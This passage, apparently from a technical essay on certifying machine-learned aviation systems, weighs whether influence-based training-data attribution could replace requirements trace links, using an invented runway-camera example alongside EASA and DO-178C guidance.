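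An average describes a typical picture, though, not how much the network depends on all the pictures with a given tag. By the figures above, removing all the day pictures would raise the loss by 0.80, and removing all the rainy night pictures would raise it by 0.30. Someone would also still have to decide whether dry night's 11% counts as a link. Since the two formulas give opposite answers, a reviewer would want the applicant to choose one before seeing the results.

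Real scores would be messier because some are negative. If the training set also contained 500 snow pictures at −0.002 each, the total would fall from 1.86 to 0.86. The shares would become 93% for day, 88% for dry night, 35% for rainy night and −116% for snow.

Pictures also carry several tags. For the sign reader, Dmitriev and colleagues required pictures from three airports, in four kinds of weather, at four times of day, and in three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways offset. A foggy picture taken at dusk would add its influence to several rows. Giving every combination its own row would avoid this but would require 1,296 rows for 552 pictures.

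Tagging is also not yet routine. Werner says one of the main challenges remaining in EASA's framework is traceability from a system's operating conditions, through the ODD, to the network.

Adding up scores also introduces errors, because group estimates can rank groups well and still get the sizes of their effects badly wrong. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) found that these errors are associated with the spread of scores within a group, so engineers could flag any tag whose pictures have very different scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a correction for interactions between pairs of examples. Better estimates would make the shares more accurate but would not help engineers tell which shares are links.

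### Complete implementation

A reviewer who finds no code beneath one of the altitude alert's requirements knows somebody forgot to write it. The table allows a similar check. DataTrace can confirm that ten rainy-night pictures are in the training set, but not that they affected the trained model. If the table showed that those pictures had almost no influence on any rainy-night output, the engineers would know the pictures were either faulty or unnecessary.

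However, a large share does not show that the network meets the requirement. The network in the example could miss the runway completely, and the shares would still add up to 100%. A share of zero does not show that the network fails, because it might still work on rainy nights after learning from dry nights and rainy days. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) considers it infeasible to use traceability to show that the implementation of a learned function is complete.

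Aravantinos and Diehl describe a typical trace link as a comment above a function, with the requirement's number in it. The link itself may prove no more than an attribution score does, since an engineer could easily type the comment above the wrong function. But a reviewer can read the function and object, whereas the only thing to check in a score of +0.03 is the calculation. A few thousand test pictures of wet runways at night are much better evidence that the camera meets its requirement, and the applicant has to collect them anyway.

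### Unintended function

The line that silences the altitude alert stands out because it is the only line without a requirement. No picture stands out this way in the tagged table, because every picture has a tag. The 3,000 pictures with bright approach lights do show runways at night in rain, and their labels and tags are correct, so the row for rainy night would look normal.

Finer tags might help. If the engineers tagged each picture with its airport, they might notice that nearly all the support for rainy night outputs comes from a few airports, and ask what those airports have in common. That lead would be useful, but a count of rainy night pictures by airport would probably provide it too. If they tagged the lights, the table could show the problem directly, but engineers who have already thought of the lights can test the network on a runway with dim ones.

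The table also covers fewer conditions than trace links do. A reviewer who traces code upwards goes through every line, including the one that runs only below 1,000 feet. Attribution can only explain an output that has been produced, so the table covers only the conditions that somebody tested. If the camera behaves oddly when low sun shines through rain, and no test picture shows that combination, the table will not include the behavior.

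According to *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, developers who cannot justify each part of the implementation cannot guarantee that it has no unintended behaviour. The paper lists biased data, wrong labels and inadequate training as possible causes of such behaviour. Attribution can help with some of these causes one at a time, but it does not restore the guarantee.

### Changes

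Attribution could predict the size of a change's effect, whereas a trace link only marks an item as affected or not. Suppose the engineers plan to remove 200 badly focused pictures from the runway camera's training set. Before retraining, they could add up those pictures' attribution scores for each test output to predict how much that output will change.

However, a team can save work only on the items it can safely leave alone. Changing the altitude limit leaves the rest of the alert's code as it was, but retraining changes nearly every weight in the camera's network. A prediction that 4,600 of 5,000 test outputs will barely change doesn't make it safe to skip those tests, particularly when the prediction may be wrong for some of them.

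Skipping them would save very little anyway, because at 25 pictures a second the network can go through all 5,000 in less than four minutes. The expensive work is flying new approaches and having people label and review the pictures. Attribution could help a team decide which approaches to fly first, but the team would still have to test the whole ODD.

Some changes don't involve the training data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects an impact analysis whenever an applicant changes the computer that runs the network or the environment used to develop it. A new processor that rounds numbers differently could slightly shift the network's estimate of the runway corners, and no influence score would help predict that shift.

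### Tests and coverage

Engineers can link tests to requirements without attribution by labelling each test image with the requirement it checks. Finding what the tests have missed is harder, because structural coverage shows this for ordinary code but not for a neural network.

Attribution could provide a different measure, in which a training picture counts as covered if it noticeably influenced at least one test output. If a picture influenced none of them, the network would have learned either nothing from it or something that the tests never examine, and the engineers would want to know in either case. With a sensible cut-off for "noticeable", one black image would no longer be enough for 100% coverage.

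The difficulty is choosing a cut-off. In the invented example, a single test picture of a rainy night covers all 1,000 training pictures at a cut-off of 0.0005, 20% of them at 0.002 and 1% at 0.01. Nearly identical frames would often count as uncovered, because removing one of them changes so little. Statement coverage needs no cut-off, since a statement either ran or did not.

*RBT4DNN* (2025) starts from the requirements instead. Each requirement has the form "if a condition is true, the network shall do something", and a glossary defines the condition's terms as facts about the input. A requirement for the runway camera might be "if it is night and raining, the network shall place every corner within five pixels of its true position". Engineers can then choose test pictures that satisfy the condition, without looking at the training set.

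This is the better method for basing tests on requirements. It would not reveal anything the network had learned beyond its requirements, so a coverage measure based on influence might still add to it. Before accepting that measure, an authority would need evidence that low coverage correlates with missed faults.

### Investigation

Attribution suits this job best, because an investigator wants to know what would have happened with different training data. With the records EASA already expects, an investigator can trace a missed runway only to the training set as a whole. A tagged table could narrow the search to the pictures under one or two tags.

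Nautiyal's preprint comes closest to testing such a table. It combines influence scores by source for sets of financial and criminal records and measures how often the highest-scoring source is the right one.

| Data | Combined influence | Size of the query's gradient alone |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal records | 0.630 | 0.466 |
| Home loans | 0.567 | 0.524 |
| Online lending | 0.670 | 0.619 |
| Bank marketing | 0.481 | 0.503 |

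Adding influence helped on three of the four data sets. These results may not carry over to runway pictures, because each source in the tests supplied certain columns of a table, while a runway picture comes entirely from one source.

An investigator can work with leads that are wrong a third or half of the time. If the table points to pictures from one airport, retraining without them will show whether they mattered, and if they didn't, the investigator has lost a day. A certification record with that many wrong links would be worse than no record, because other engineers would rely on it without retraining to check the links.

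### What an item is for

An attribution score measures a training example's effect on an output, while a trace link records that an item is there because of a requirement, so even perfectly accurate scores would not be trace links. Aravantinos and Diehl see trace links as valuable because they make people think about that justification.

A component's effect often differs from its purpose. Deleting the part of the operating system that schedules programs would silence the altitude alert, but nobody wrote the scheduler to meet the requirement about 200 feet. Conversely, if an aircraft has two altimeters and either one is enough, removing one changes nothing, even though both are there for the same requirement. Similarly, each of two nearly identical frames of a rainy runway may have almost no influence while the other is in the training set.

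The tags don't solve this, because they record why an engineer included a picture, not what the network learned from it. A picture tagged "rainy night" is in the training set so that the network learns to find runways on rainy nights. The score measures how much the picture affected the network, but the effect could be large because the picture taught the network to look for bright lights. Both entries in the table would then be correct, but a reviewer would be wrong to conclude from them that the picture taught the network to find runways in the rain.

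The argument that safety depends on what a product does, and not on why its parts are there, supports doing without the missing link rather than replacing it with influence scores. If only behaviour matters, testing examines it more directly than attribution does. EASA may already have moved some way towards judging safety by behaviour alone. When Dmitriev and colleagues compared DO-178C's objectives with EASA's 2023 guidance, they found nothing in the guidance that corresponds to tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones.

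### Pictures that are not there

Attribution can't score missing pictures, so the tagged table doesn't show gaps in the data. If the ten rainy night pictures were missing from the invented example and the other scores stayed the same, the shares would be 51% for day and 49% for dry night. The table would look complete because the shares would still add up to 100%.

A count shows the gap at once, since the row for rainy night would contain a zero. It can also reveal less obvious problems. The matrix that Dmitriev and colleagues produced with DataTrace lists 228 pictures in fair weather, 108 in rain, 96 in fog and 48 in snow, for a total of 480. The same matrix has 552 pictures with a distance tag, so at least 72 pictures have no weather tag, although the data requirements name only those four kinds of weather.

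A count is useful only if somebody has chosen the right categories. Aravantinos and Diehl propose that engineers write a "domain coverage model", which divides a broad requirement into parts, so that "urban" becomes one-way streets, roundabouts and so on. Each picture traces to a part. They say engineers should further divide a part that has too many pictures, though they don't specify how many that is, and that a part with too few is probably too narrow.

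Attribution could help with that judgement. Each rainy night picture in the example has 30 times the influence of a day picture, which suggests that the network depends heavily on very few examples. A score that high could point to a condition with few examples even if no tag described it. A single picture of dim approach lights might stand out, and an engineer might wonder why there were no others, but the training set would have to contain at least one such picture.

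### Causes outside the data

Aravantinos and Diehl replace low-level requirements with the training set, the network's architecture, and what they call the learning configuration. The last includes the loss, the step size, the random starting values, and the versions of the software and hardware used for training. The training pictures determine the network only in combination with the other two.

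Attribution covers only the training pictures, so it divides the whole effect among them even when the cause is elsewhere. Suppose the network misses a runway because the aircraft pitched down and the camera's software cropped the runway out of the frame. Attribution would still score every training picture and produce a table of each tag's share, and an investigator who trusted the table might spend weeks on the wrong problem.

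The architecture can also determine which rule a network learns when several fit the same data. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) studied tasks with more than one solution. Under certain conditions, standard image networks consistently learned a complicated rule even though a simple one, a straight boundary between the classes, fitted the training and test data perfectly. If the runway camera's network relies more on lights than on runway edges for a similar reason, replacing pictures might not be the best fix.

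A good reply to this objection is that DO-178C does not make developers trace everything. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that software architecture doesn't trace back to the high-level requirements, because it is a design decision. An applicant could also treat the network's layers and loss as design decisions, document and freeze them, and use attribution only for the data. Attribution scores for one fixed training run already take these choices as given.

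The reply works less well for the starting weights. A random number generator, not a person, picks them, and different ones can change which pictures matter to an output. A training picture may therefore not have the same effect in another network, whereas a programmer who moves the altitude alert's code to another aircraft can expect each line to do the same thing.

Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing the engineers' decisions instead. Each new version of the network would trace to the version before it and to a measured improvement that justified the change. This covers changes to the data and also changes to the architecture and the loss, which attribution cannot trace. They admit that a developer could get around it by handing over only the final version and claiming it was a lucky first attempt.

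### Whether the data set is the requirement

The case for attribution would be much stronger if the training set were itself the requirement. An attribution score would then link an output to part of its specification, and engineers wouldn't need tags or a requirement written in words.

Several sources come close to this view. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) describes a data set as, "to some extent", a version of the specification that lists its cases one by one. It would therefore have developers check every input and its answer against the written specification before training. Dmitriev and colleagues treat their data sets as high-level requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants data to cover the whole range of valid inputs in order to "define the intended behavior", and that it measures a model's precision against the outputs those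 data specify.

In one aviation project, the training data are almost literally the specification. ACAS X, which tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, works from a large set of precalculated data. Werner describes attempts to replace these data with neural networks, because the data are hard to fit on certified avionics hardware. The networks lose some accuracy, so a design called Safety Net combines them with other means of making sure that the compressed data are correct. Attribution would add nothing here, because the original data already contain the right answers and engineers can compare the network's output with them directly.

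The runway camera has no such table. Each frame it captures in flight is new, so the right answer for that frame isn't in the training set. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that covering individual examples does not show that a system handles the general case, and they suggest more testing as a partial remedy.

Two data points are enough to show what is missing. Suppose that a specification consists of the examples (1, 1) and (2, 2). The rule $y = x$ fits both, and so does

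$$y = x^2 - 2x + 2$$

At $x = 3$ the first rule gives 3 and the second gives 5. Both answers are consistent with the two examples. Attribution could link each answer to those same examples, and a reviewer who followed the links would still not know which answer the specification required.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes the same problem in networks. Many models can fit one training set closely, and features that predicted the answer well in training may become irrelevant or misleading elsewhere. The bright approach lights are an example. All 3,000 rainy night pictures have their corners marked correctly, and a network that detects lights would match those marks as well as one that detects runways. If the pictures were the whole requirement, the light detector would meet it. The failure in Bergen would then trace to 3,000 correct pieces of specification, none of which the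 network had violated.

People who work with data-driven systems usually write some of the requirement in words. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) built a system that uses voltage measurements at different currents to recognise which LED is connected to an aircraft's computer. Laboratory measurements describe what each LED looks like to the system, but no number of them can show what it should do when someone connects a motor. The researchers had to add a separate requirement that the system cope with other devices, and they added a second network to detect unfamiliar inputs. They still list validating requirements that come from data as an open research question.

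*Compile by Training* (2026) goes further by starting with a developer's plain-language description of a function, such as extracting the document numbers from one type of link and ignoring another type. Larger models generate examples from the description, and a small model learns from them. Each example has a known source in the text, so no one has to tag it separately. If the small model makes a mistake, the developer can determine the right answer from the description, even if no example covers the case.

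*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) recommends a partial specification of behaviour for cars, alongside requirements on the data. The runway camera's engineers could similarly specify that changing the brightness of the approach lights shall not move any corner by more than one pixel. No single training picture expresses that rule. The engineers can test it by dimming the lights in existing pictures and running the network again, and a network that had learned to rely on bright lights would fail the test.
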